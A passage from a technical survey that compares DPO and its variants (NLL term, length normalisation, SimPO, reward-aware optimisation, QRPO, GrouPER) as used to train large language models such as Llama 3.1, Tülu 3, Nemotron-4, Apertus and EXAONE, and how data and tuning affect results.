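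The finding applies to data in which the chosen solutions could be imitated with little harm, because nearly all of them came from the model itself and all ended in the right answer. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the NLL term is necessary for responses written by other models, or how the method would perform on tasks without a single best answer. Xiao and colleagues had found that adding an NLL term to DPO lowered its win rate on summaries and dialogue.

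Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, each time using the latest model to write new solutions. GSM8K accuracy reached 78.0% after the second round and 81.6% after the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, so the second round's gain did not come just from having more pairs.

### The NLL term in Llama 3.1

Meta adopted the NLL term for Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the work on Llama 2 and says Meta used the term because it preserves the desired format and stops the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Meta set the term's coefficient to 0.2 and DPO's β to 0.1.

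If Meta averaged the term over tokens, as in the earlier work, its effect was small. In state B of the worked pair, it would add 0.002 to DPO's upward push of 0.033 on the chosen response. In the entanglement example where DPO changed the chosen log-probability by −1, adding the term would make the change about −0.76, so the chosen response would still lose probability. The term matters more later in training. Once a pair's weight w had fallen to 0.02, the term and DPO would push a 100-token chosen response equally hard.

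Meta also removed special formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens mark the sender, recipient and end of each message. When they contributed to the loss, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesises that the loss pushes the probability of these tokens both up and down, because they occur in both the chosen and the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their analysis of shared text.

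Meta made both changes to address problems it had observed, but its account of the DPO stage does not give scores with and without them or state the size of the models that had the problems. Meta also trained in six rounds, with new preference data each time, and averaged models trained with different data or settings. The strong results of the finished models therefore cannot show how much either change contributed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is more definite about PPO. It reports that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

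DPO-Positive, another loss meant to keep the chosen response likely, has also been used at large scale, to train the 72-billion-parameter model Smaug-72B. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces DPO-Positive's design to the observation that DPO can lower accuracy when the two responses differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues later found that the number of edits did not predict displacement, so this explanation is at best incomplete. The score of a finished model such as Smaug-72B also depends on the data and the starting model, so isolating the effect of the loss would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same pairs with plain DPO.

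### The Tülu 3 ablation

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Before choosing a preference loss, they compared DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO and PPO. They had invented none of these methods and needed one that worked across many skills. Their twelve development scores cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety, and only one comes from AlpacaEval 2.

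All the runs used UltraFeedback and started from an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. The table lists every run.

| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | β | Passes over the data | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.0325 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
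| DPO | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only method to beat the starting checkpoint, though it did so in only two of its six runs. They ran the original DPO only once.

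The runs also differed in the number of passes over the data. The winning run made one pass and scored 3.9 points higher than a run with the same settings and three passes, which scored 53.4. The winner beat DPO, which made three passes, by 2.1 points, so the two would have tied if training for a single pass had helped DPO a little over half as much.

A fairer comparison uses only the runs with DPO's learning rate, batch size and number of passes. In these runs, length-normalised DPO scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7, against 55.2 for DPO. On this evidence, length normalisation had no clear advantage, and a poor choice of β could make it score much lower.

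SimPO's two runs are also a weak test of that loss. They made one pass with batches four times as large, so they had a quarter as many updates as the winning run, and both ended below the starting checkpoint. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, however, SimPO raised the average of the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model by 5.2 points, one point less than DPO. That experiment used different preference data and tuned the dataset size, loss settings and learning rate, which was at most 0.3 millionths. SimPO's early failure therefore reflects the conditions of those runs more than the loss itself.

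In the later result, about 70% of SimPO's deficit on the average of eleven scores comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4% and DPO 36.1%. This is surprising because AlpacaEval 2 was where SimPO led DPO most reliably in the papers by SimPO's inventors and their rivals. On programming, SimPO was ahead by about a point.

Lambert and colleagues do not state the size of the early checkpoint. It was probably an 8-billion-parameter model, because they ran most of their preference-data experiments at that size, and their 70-billion-parameter models scored above 71. They then used length-normalised DPO with β = 5 and one pass for the final models at both sizes.

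They did not compare losses again at 70 billion parameters, but they compared learning rates on two mixtures of preference data. With the first mixture, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored best, at 72.7, and lower rates scored about 71. With the final mixture, 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 71.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ scored 74.4. The best learning rate changed with the data, and a wrong choice lowered the score by more than the difference in scores between the losses in the original ablation.

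The 405-billion-parameter model inherited most of the recipe, and Lambert and colleagues say that the computation required limited tuning. Its listed settings include β = 5 but don't name the variant. The value points strongly to length-normalised DPO, because in ordinary DPO at β = 5 a margin of only 1 nat would reduce a pair's weight to 0.7%, and training would almost stop. Preference training raised the model's average score, excluding safety, from 76.3 to 79.0 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%, but lowered its MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%. The loss evidently still works at 405 billion parameters, but there is no ordinary DPO run at that size to show whether it works better than the original.

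The team made its choice on a small model because one preference-training run took 80 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters and about 1,200 at 70 billion. Training time also counted against PPO. In a second, more careful comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time. Lambert and colleagues had not tuned PPO's reward model and accept that PPO might do better with more effort.

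### Reward-aware preference optimisation in Nemotron-4

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 340 billion parameters, trained with one round of DPO and three rounds of a new method. During DPO, the team saw likelihood displacement, which also occurs in small academic experiments. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. Long training led to overfitting, and gains on one test usually came with losses on another.

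NVIDIA's first remedy was to supplement DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen responses, and to select pairs whose chosen responses scored well under a reward model. The SFT loss had a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001, compared with 0.2 in Meta's Llama 3.1. But NVIDIA's β was also 30 to 300 times smaller than Meta's, so the gradient from the DPO loss was much weaker too.

The new method, reward-aware preference optimisation, uses the reward model's scores to set a separate target for each pair. (NVIDIA abbreviates it to RPO, as others do regularised preference optimisation, which is a different method.) Let q be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label, given the reward scores, and p the probability implied by the language model:

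q = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), p = σ( β(a − b) )

loss = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

This is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities q and p. It reaches zero when β times the margin equals the difference in reward. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reward difference of 3 has a target margin of 30 nats, while a pair of nearly equal responses, with a difference of 0.2, has a target of 2. DPO would keep widening the margin in both cases. NVIDIA argues that this widening makes the model unlearn good responses that were only slightly worse than their partners.

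Apart from a constant, the loss equals that of conservative DPO with a separate error rate, 1 − q, for each pair. If the reward model's scores are accurate, it fixes DPO's lack of an upper limit on the margin. But like DPO's loss, it depends only on the margin, so it cannot prevent displacement by itself, and NVIDIA kept a small SFT term.

The table shows the scores after each stage. All are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of 10. HumanEval is a programming test.

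| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed most scores, whereas the first round of the new method raised IFEval by 16.5 points and GSM8K by 2.6. The difference may not be due to the new loss alone, because NVIDIA changed much else at the same time. The DPO round used 160,000 pairs, while the later rounds used 300,000 and filtered the chosen responses less strictly for quality. The later rounds also gave the SFT term a smaller weight and searched values of β up to 1 instead of 0.003. The new method also started from the model that DPO had trained.

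The data could explain much of the jump on IFEval. NVIDIA's synthetic preference data included instruction-following prompts for which a program checked the responses, and IFEval tests the same skill. If the larger dataset contained more of these pairs, training on it with any reasonable loss might have raised the score. The comparison lacks the control that would test this, a second round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs.

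The later rounds were also less uniformly beneficial than NVIDIA's summary suggests. HumanEval scores fell in the second round and MT-Bench scores in the third, though both tests are small enough that these changes could be noise. The whole sequence of stages improved a 340-billion-parameter model, but the figures do not establish that reward-aware targets beat DPO at that size.

### Repairs outside the loss

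Teams building large models have also dealt with DPO's weaknesses without changing its loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that unfiltered preference pairs are biased towards length, and reports that controlling length during DPO made answers much shorter. Performance on the tests fell somewhat, but the more concise models could then gain more from reinforcement learning. Length normalisation in the loss is therefore one of several ways to manage answer length.

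*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example, which concerns architecture. It describes the training of a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The model is far smaller than the frontier-scale models but shares their basic design. In 26 of its 27 layers, a router sends each token to six of 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts.

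If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the others would contribute little, so Instella-MoE's training balances the load in two ways. After each step, it slightly adjusts every expert's routing score to make busy experts less likely to be chosen and idle ones more likely. An extra loss term also penalises uneven use.

Liu and colleagues ran DPO on pairs released with Olmo 3, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The DPO loss converged, but the model's accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

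Liu and colleagues suspected load balancing, whose settings suited the much higher learning rates of earlier training stages. DPO changes the model's parameters only slightly at each step, but load balancing's adjustments to the routing scores do not shrink with the learning rate. To test this, they compared two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on.

| | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
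|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top expert differed from the SFT model's | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between the six chosen experts and the SFT model's | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 0.42 means that about three and a half of the six experts stayed the same. For more than half of the tokens, the top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's. With load balancing off, DPO improved the helpfulness and quality of responses while preserving reasoning.

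This test isolates its cause better than most comparisons of losses do, although the account of the repair does not give the size of the drop in accuracy. If the team had responded to the drop by trying other losses, it might have blamed DPO for a fault in the routing. A variant might have scored better simply because it needed fewer updates, leaving the routing less time to drift. The loss comparisons in the earlier sections could not have revealed the problem, because they used dense models.

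## Which preference objectives the makers of the largest models use

In 2025 and 2026, some developers kept the original DPO, some adopted a variant, and some had no offline preference stage. Their training recipes show which losses they trust with an expensive model and what they use them for. This evidence is observational, since developers seldom train a second model with plain DPO for comparison.

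### DPO and its variants in recent recipes

Many small open models are trained on preferences soon after SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how models learn to flatter users, lists DPO as the preference stage of Olmo 3 7B and APO as that of SmolLM3 3B. In several larger models, preference training comes after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and is used to repair the side effects of that reinforcement learning.

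*Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes how developers used DPO on LuckyStar, a Korean–English model with 111 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning had made its answers wordy. They labelled direct answers as chosen and the model's own wordy ones as rejected. DPO tends to lengthen answers, but these pairs favoured short ones. The developers kept the learning rate low to protect the reasoning and tool use that the model had just learned. Meta also put a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning in Llama 4, released in April 2025. It warned that too much SFT and DPO beforehand could limit what the model explores during reinforcement learning.

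Other teams use preference training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages. The first improved multilingual ability, reasoning and safety the most, and made coding and writing slightly worse. For the second, the developers split long research tasks into decisive steps and paired a better continuation with a worse one at each step, to teach the model to use its search tools before reinforcement learning began.

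*Bathys* (2026), which describes a search agent, compared KTO with DPO for the same preparatory role and chose KTO, which gave a stronger and more stable checkpoint. Both methods drew on the same pool of preference data, but KTO learned from individually labelled examples and DPO from pairs. The paper notes that it compared whole recipes and did not isolate the effect of the loss.

LG AI Research, the laboratory of the South Korean company LG, has changed its objective more than once. It trained EXAONE Deep with SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning (LG AI Research, 2025). *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes a switch to SimPER, and the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) introduces a successor called GrouPER. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), published three months later, reports that the laboratory returned to DPO for images but kept GrouPER for text. In Switzerland, Hernández-Cano,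 Hägele and colleagues chose a loss called QRPO for Apertus, a family of models with openly released data and code (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Preference objective | Place in the pipeline | Published comparison with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 | DPO | after SFT, before reinforcement learning | uses DPO |
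| EXAONE Deep | up to 32 | DPO | alongside SFT and online reinforcement learning | uses DPO |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 | SimPER | after reinforcement learning, in two stages | none in the main text |
| EXAONE 4.5 | 33 | DPO for images, GrouPER for text | several points, before and after reinforcement learning | none in the main text |
| Apertus | 70 | length-normalised QRPO | after SFT | yes, described without scores |
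| LuckyStar | 111 | DPO | after reinforcement learning | uses DPO |
| K-EXAONE | 236 (23 per token) | GrouPER | after reinforcement learning | none in the main text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17 per token) | DPO | after online reinforcement learning | uses DPO |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 (37 per token) | not named on the model card | – | – |

Model size does not separate developers who use DPO from those who use a variant, since DPO appears at 7 and at 400 billion parameters and variants appear in between. When applying the results of earlier experiments, the point in the training pipeline where preference optimisation is used matters more than size. Most of those experiments started from SFT or ordinary chat models and measured conversational quality. A lead on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weak evidence of which loss would shorten a reasoning model's answers without harming its mathematics.

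### QRPO in Apertus

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) starts from the same formula for the reward as DPO. Where DPO compares two responses so that the normalising constant Z cancels, QRPO makes Z computable and fits each response on its own:

loss = ( R − β · log Z − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] )².

R is not the raw reward but its quantile, the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that score no higher. Quantiles of those responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and whatever scale the reward model uses. The normalising constant is the average of exp(R/β) over them, which is now a simple integral:

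Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 ).

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated each quantile from ten answers by the SFT model. An answer that scores at least as high as nine of the ten has R = 0.9. They also normalised for length by replacing β throughout the loss with 5 divided by the number of tokens in the response. This coefficient averaged about 0.03, the value for a response of roughly 170 tokens.

Setting the loss to zero gives the log-ratio that training aims for, in nats:

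| Quantile of the response | 50 tokens (coefficient 0.1) | about 170 tokens (0.03) | 500 tokens (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.6 |
| 0.9 | +1.3 | +0.2 | −5.4 |
| 0.5 | −2.7 | −13.2 | −45.4 |
| 0.1 | −6.7 | −26.5 | −85.4 |

Under these targets, only responses in about the top tenth should become more likely at the average length, and an answer of median quality should become around 500,000 times less likely. Length normalisation keeps the changes per token roughly comparable for poor answers, but the loss still depends on length. At a quantile of 0.9, a 50-token answer should gain probability and a 500-token answer should lose it. Length normalisation also makes the normalising constant differ between responses to the same prompt, so the targets are certain to add up to a proper probability distribution only if good and bad answers are equally common at every length, which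 is unlikely in practice.

QRPO is a pointwise loss, so it distinguishes the two states of the worked pair. If the chosen response has a quantile of 1.0 and 100 tokens, and the rejected one has a quantile of 0.1 and 50 tokens, their target log-ratios are +3.0 and −6.7. Their losses add up to 0.47 before training, 0.03 in state A and 1.48 in state B. Like Cal-DPO, QRPO would push both responses up from state B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite this kind of displacement as one reason for avoiding DPO. Their other reason is that a reward records how good each answer is, rather than only which of a pair is better.

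The QRPO experiments used training data that loses much of the finer reward signal. For each ordinary prompt, they used one response that scored above all ten of the SFT model's answers, which gives it a quantile of 1.0, and one from below the 20th percentile, with a quantile of about 0.2 or less. Training on such extremes is close to using a fixed target for each label, as Cal-DPO does. If QRPO has an advantage over DPO here, the pointwise targets therefore probably explain more of it than the finer reward signal.

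QRPO uses quantiles, so it needs only the order of the answers. In the second part of the training, this let the team use the same loss for a reward model's scores and a language model's rankings. The rankings were for about 73,000 of the 453,000 prompts, which concerned politically or morally contested subjects for which the team did not want to rely on a standard reward model. A language model rated the answers to these prompts from 1 to 9 against a charter of eleven principles based on Swiss constitutional values, then ranked the five best by comparing them in pairs.

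Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO on the same pairs, using standard and length-normalised forms of each. Length normalisation consistently helped both losses. QRPO and DPO gave similar results at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. This is one of very few reports of a variant beating DPO at 70 billion parameters. It contrasts with the chat results of Gorbatovski and colleagues at 8 billion parameters, where pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones, although their explanation would allow that gap to close in larger models.

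The finding is hard to assess because the account of it doesn't give scores or the number of runs, or describe any search over settings for DPO. The best learning rate can change with model size, and the team used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for QRPO at 8 billion parameters but 1 × 10⁻⁷ at 70 billion. The sensitivity of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to its learning rate suggests that less tuning of DPO at the larger size could alone have produced the difference.

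### From SimPER to GrouPER at LG

When LG AI Research switched to SimPER, it also gave preference training a new role. Reinforcement learning had made EXAONE 4.0 better at reasoning but worse at other tasks, so LG added two rounds of preference training afterwards, using 4 to 16 new answers from the model to each prompt. In the first round, the chosen response to a reasoning problem was the shortest correct answer, which taught the model to reason in fewer tokens. The second round rewarded answers that people would prefer and that stayed in the right language. It reused some data from the first round for stability.

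LG's researchers do not explain why they chose SimPER over other losses without a reference model. It may have appealed to them because it has no coefficients to tune, which saves more money the larger the model is. They did not invent SimPER, so their use of it at least suggests that outsiders found it usable at 32 billion parameters.

GrouPER, short for group-wise SimPER, extends the loss from a pair to a group of G responses. The model as it stood before this stage writes the responses, and a mixture of fixed rules and a judge model with a written marking scheme gives each one a reward. The loss is

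loss = −(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in response i, as in SimPER, and Aᵢ is a weight between −1 and 1. LG AI Research obtains the weights in two steps. It first standardises the rewards in the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then stretches the results so that the worst response gets −1 and the best +1.

The first step has no effect on the outcome, because stretching the rewards to a fixed range undoes any earlier shift or change of scale. The weight is simply

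Aᵢ = 2 · (rᵢ − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward) − 1.

With two responses, the weights are +1 and −1 and GrouPER's loss is half of SimPER's, so it behaves the same way as SimPER on the worked pair. The two differ on larger groups. Rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1 give weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and −1, so training pushes up the three good answers and pushes down the bad one. SimPER would use only one pair, such as the best and worst answers.

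Stretching also exaggerates small differences between rewards. Rewards of 5.9, 5.8, 5.7 and 5.1 give the same four weights, although the answers are nearly equal in quality. Small errors by the judge then have as much influence as real differences. NVIDIA designed its reward-aware loss for Nemotron-4 to avoid this.

The weights also need not add up to zero. In the example they sum to 1.25, so the model can lower its loss by making all four answers more likely. If the rewards were 9, 3, 2 and 1, the weights would sum to −1.25 and the model could lower its loss by making all four less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that inspired GrouPER, avoids this imbalance by subtracting the group's mean reward. Experiments would have to show whether the imbalance matters in practice, and it may well average out over many prompts.

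LG AI Research writes that GrouPER improves performance in general domains such as chat, safety and instruction following. The main text of the report does not isolate that effect, because it gives no scores from before the preference stage and no run with SimPER or DPO in GrouPER's place. It compares finished models instead. With reasoning switched on, K-EXAONE scored 67.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and EXAONE 4.0 scored 36.0. On LG's own safety test, the scores were 96.1 and 58.0.

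The new loss, which replaced the older model's SimPER, may have contributed to these large gains, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect. K-EXAONE also has seven times as many parameters in total, a different architecture, new training data and a revised reinforcement learning stage that also covered instruction following. The gains are uneven too. With reasoning switched off, K-EXAONE led its predecessor by only 0.7 points on IFEval, another test of instruction following.

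LG AI Research already had its own preference loss when it trained EXAONE 4.5, but it still used DPO for reading text in images, interpreting charts and other visual tasks. It kept the original default of β = 0.1 and said it chose DPO because the reference model makes training stable. For text, it used GrouPER with groups of four to make better use of datasets with several rejected answers per prompt.

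That stability may not come from the reference model, because adding one to a per-token loss did not prevent collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments. LG's developers seem to have treated the two losses as suited to different data, and they do not claim that either is better overall.

LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, which is three times the size of the first K-EXAONE, on 31 July 2026. It reported an average of 70.1 over 24 benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the first model. The company did not name the preference objective in the announcement or the model card, so it is unclear whether it still used GrouPER at the larger size. In the model card, it attributes the progress to a larger network built by expanding the old one, further pretraining, harder training problems and post-training in general. The largest model known to have used GrouPER is therefore the first K-EXAONE, which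 has 236 billion parameters.

### House preference and missing records

Apertus and K-EXAONE show that QRPO and GrouPER, respectively, can train models of 70 and 236 billion parameters without ruining them. This is useful to know, but it is not a demanding test, because a model can be competent despite a mediocre preference stage if its pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning were good. DPO has passed the same test in Llama 4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

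Teams also tend to use preference objectives they invented. Matrenok, lead author of the paper that introduced QRPO, contributed to Apertus, whose makers list that paper among the project's publications. LG developed GrouPER, and NVIDIA developed reward-aware preference optimisation. These choices are reasonable, because inventors understand their own method best and may get better results from it than others would. But a laboratory gives much weaker evidence for a loss by using its own than by replacing its own with someone else's. LG's return to DPO for images somewhat resembles such a replacement, although LG did not publish the comparison behind it.

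The teams' choices are also not independent of one another. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues took length normalisation from Tülu 3, and their β of 5 matches the value used there. They tested length normalisation again themselves, so their adoption of it is better evidence than most. When a team copies a setting without testing it, the second adoption adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

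Failures are less likely to be reported. A team that tries a variant on a large model, finds no improvement and goes back to DPO has little reason to write about it, and developers never release a damaged model. The record also leaves out developers who dropped offline preference losses altogether. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning for the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, and distillation from larger models for the small ones. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 with SFT and GRPO. These recipes are not evidence for or against DPO over its variants, but they suggest that at this size developers often care more about other choices than about which offline loss to use.

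The leading closed laboratories have described their post-training in broader terms. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as its stages. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback, training on a written set of principles and training in selected character traits. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. None of these documents specifies an offline preference loss, so they don't show whether the laboratories used one.

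In December 2024, OpenAI began to offer customers DPO for fine-tuning its models, under the name preference fine-tuning. Customers supply pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers and can set β. OpenAI chose the original loss for this service over the variants that had appeared by then. A service for many customers needs a method that is well known and works tolerably on unfamiliar data, and DPO had the longest record. The service does not show which method OpenAI uses to train its own models.

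## How much data, sampling and tuning matter beside the choice of loss

Changing the preference data, the source of the responses or the learning rate often moves a model's scores by several points, even with the same loss. Most differences between well-tuned losses are smaller, so a gain attributed to a new loss could come from any of these changes. The clearest exception is adding the NLL term, which improved DPO's mathematics scores by more than fresh data did.

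### The preference data of Tülu 3

To build preference pairs for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues drew four models from a pool and had each answer the same prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The team then varied these steps.

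Adding preference pairs raised several scores when the pairs had new prompts, but not when they reused the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000, nearly the maximum, left the average score about the same and slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP. Prompts that had not been used in SFT worked slightly better than those that had, though the best mixture contained both.

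Models also did better on average when the SFT model itself wrote one response in some or all of the pairs than when other models wrote both. The choice of judge mattered much less. Five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

Data aimed at one skill did not always improve it. Pairs written for mathematics and programming failed to raise scores in those skills, but pairs for following precise instructions did help. To make these, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the relaxed prompt that broke the original constraint became the rejected response. In a separate set of instruction-following pairs, a program kept only the pairs whose chosen response met every constraint, about 26,000 in all. This filtered set raised the IFEval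 score by just 1 point.

The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 points at 70 billion. Lambert and colleagues suggest the gap grew because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than their 70-billion-parameter one. The new mixtures also had more than four times as many pairs as UltraFeedback has prompts, so quantity may explain part of the lead at both sizes.

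### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair can be enough to improve a model, even if neither response is better than the model's own. Such pairs may help even when SFT on the chosen responses would make the model worse.

A toy experiment shows an extreme case of this effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the number fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed. With the original pairs, the model learned to add headings, but nothing in the loss specified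 how many, and it went far beyond the number in either example.

The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model and kept the Tülu 3 prompts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose average score was about the same as the SFT model's, generated every chosen response, and a smaller model of the same family generated every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger Qwen model's response was better and did not use a judge to compare the two. The table gives averages over eleven tests.

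| Preference data for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched data that had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation alone. It scored slightly higher, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better, because nearly all of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2 and the researchers compared their own tuned runs with the published Tülu 3 checkpoint. The recipe also worked with OLMo 2 7B, where the weak pairs averaged 55.0 and the original preference data 54.8.

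The researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the effect of the gap from that of absolute quality. Scores rose with the average gap in GPT-4o's ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Low quality in the chosen responses still mattered, since those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, gave smaller gains than expected from the gap alone.

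Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect that this did harm because both responses were far better than what the model being trained could write. Likelihood displacement is thus more harmful with some data than with others, even under the same loss.

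A proof for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, shows why two weak teachers can help a stronger student. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its alignment with the true direction. Suppose the two teachers have alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.6. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student down towards 0.3. Training the student to agree with the better teacher and disagree with the worse one moves it along the difference between them, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the true direction. The teachers' errors add noise, but in many dimensions that noise rarely lines up with the student's errors. The student improves with high probability if training stops before it learns the noise. The proof may not carry over to language models, because their errors may be less independent.

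These results bear on the variants that protect the chosen response's probability. In a related test with pairs from older, weaker models, SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. An NLL term also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it would probably hurt on such data, though it helped when the chosen responses were correct solutions to mathematics problems.

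### Five public datasets under the same settings

*When Data is the Algorithm* compares five public preference datasets, using the same training settings for each. The table gives averages over 14 tests for two of the eight models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
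| A public mixture named after ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, selected from all five | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Across the eight models, the best of the five original datasets beat the worst by 1.9 to 5.2 points in average score. The trade-offs between individual benchmarks were larger. For example, training Llama on the programming pairs raised its HumanEval score by 12.8 points and lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 9.9.

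A separate reward model preferred the rejected response in 20–30% of the pairs in four of the datasets. UltraMix keeps only pairs where the reward model agreed with the label, and also selects prompts by quality and type. It is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but every model scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it. But the researchers enlarged their first version twice after seeing its weaknesses on the same tests, so part of this lead may come from fitting the dataset to the benchmarks.

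It is also unclear how much wrongly ordered pairs matter. In the delta learning experiments, pairs were labelled on the assumption that larger models write better answers, and these labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o brought no overall gain, with the average score going from 63.4 to 62.9. Where the two sets of labels differ, the size-based label is not necessarily wrong, and DPO seems to tolerate a fair amount of such disagreement if the chosen responses are better on average.

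Using the same settings for every run doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of datasets or losses. In Lambert and colleagues' learning-rate tests at 70 billion parameters, the final data mixture beat another one at the lower rate but lost to it at the higher rate. A team that tested only the higher rate would have discarded the better mixture.

### Fixed datasets and fresh responses

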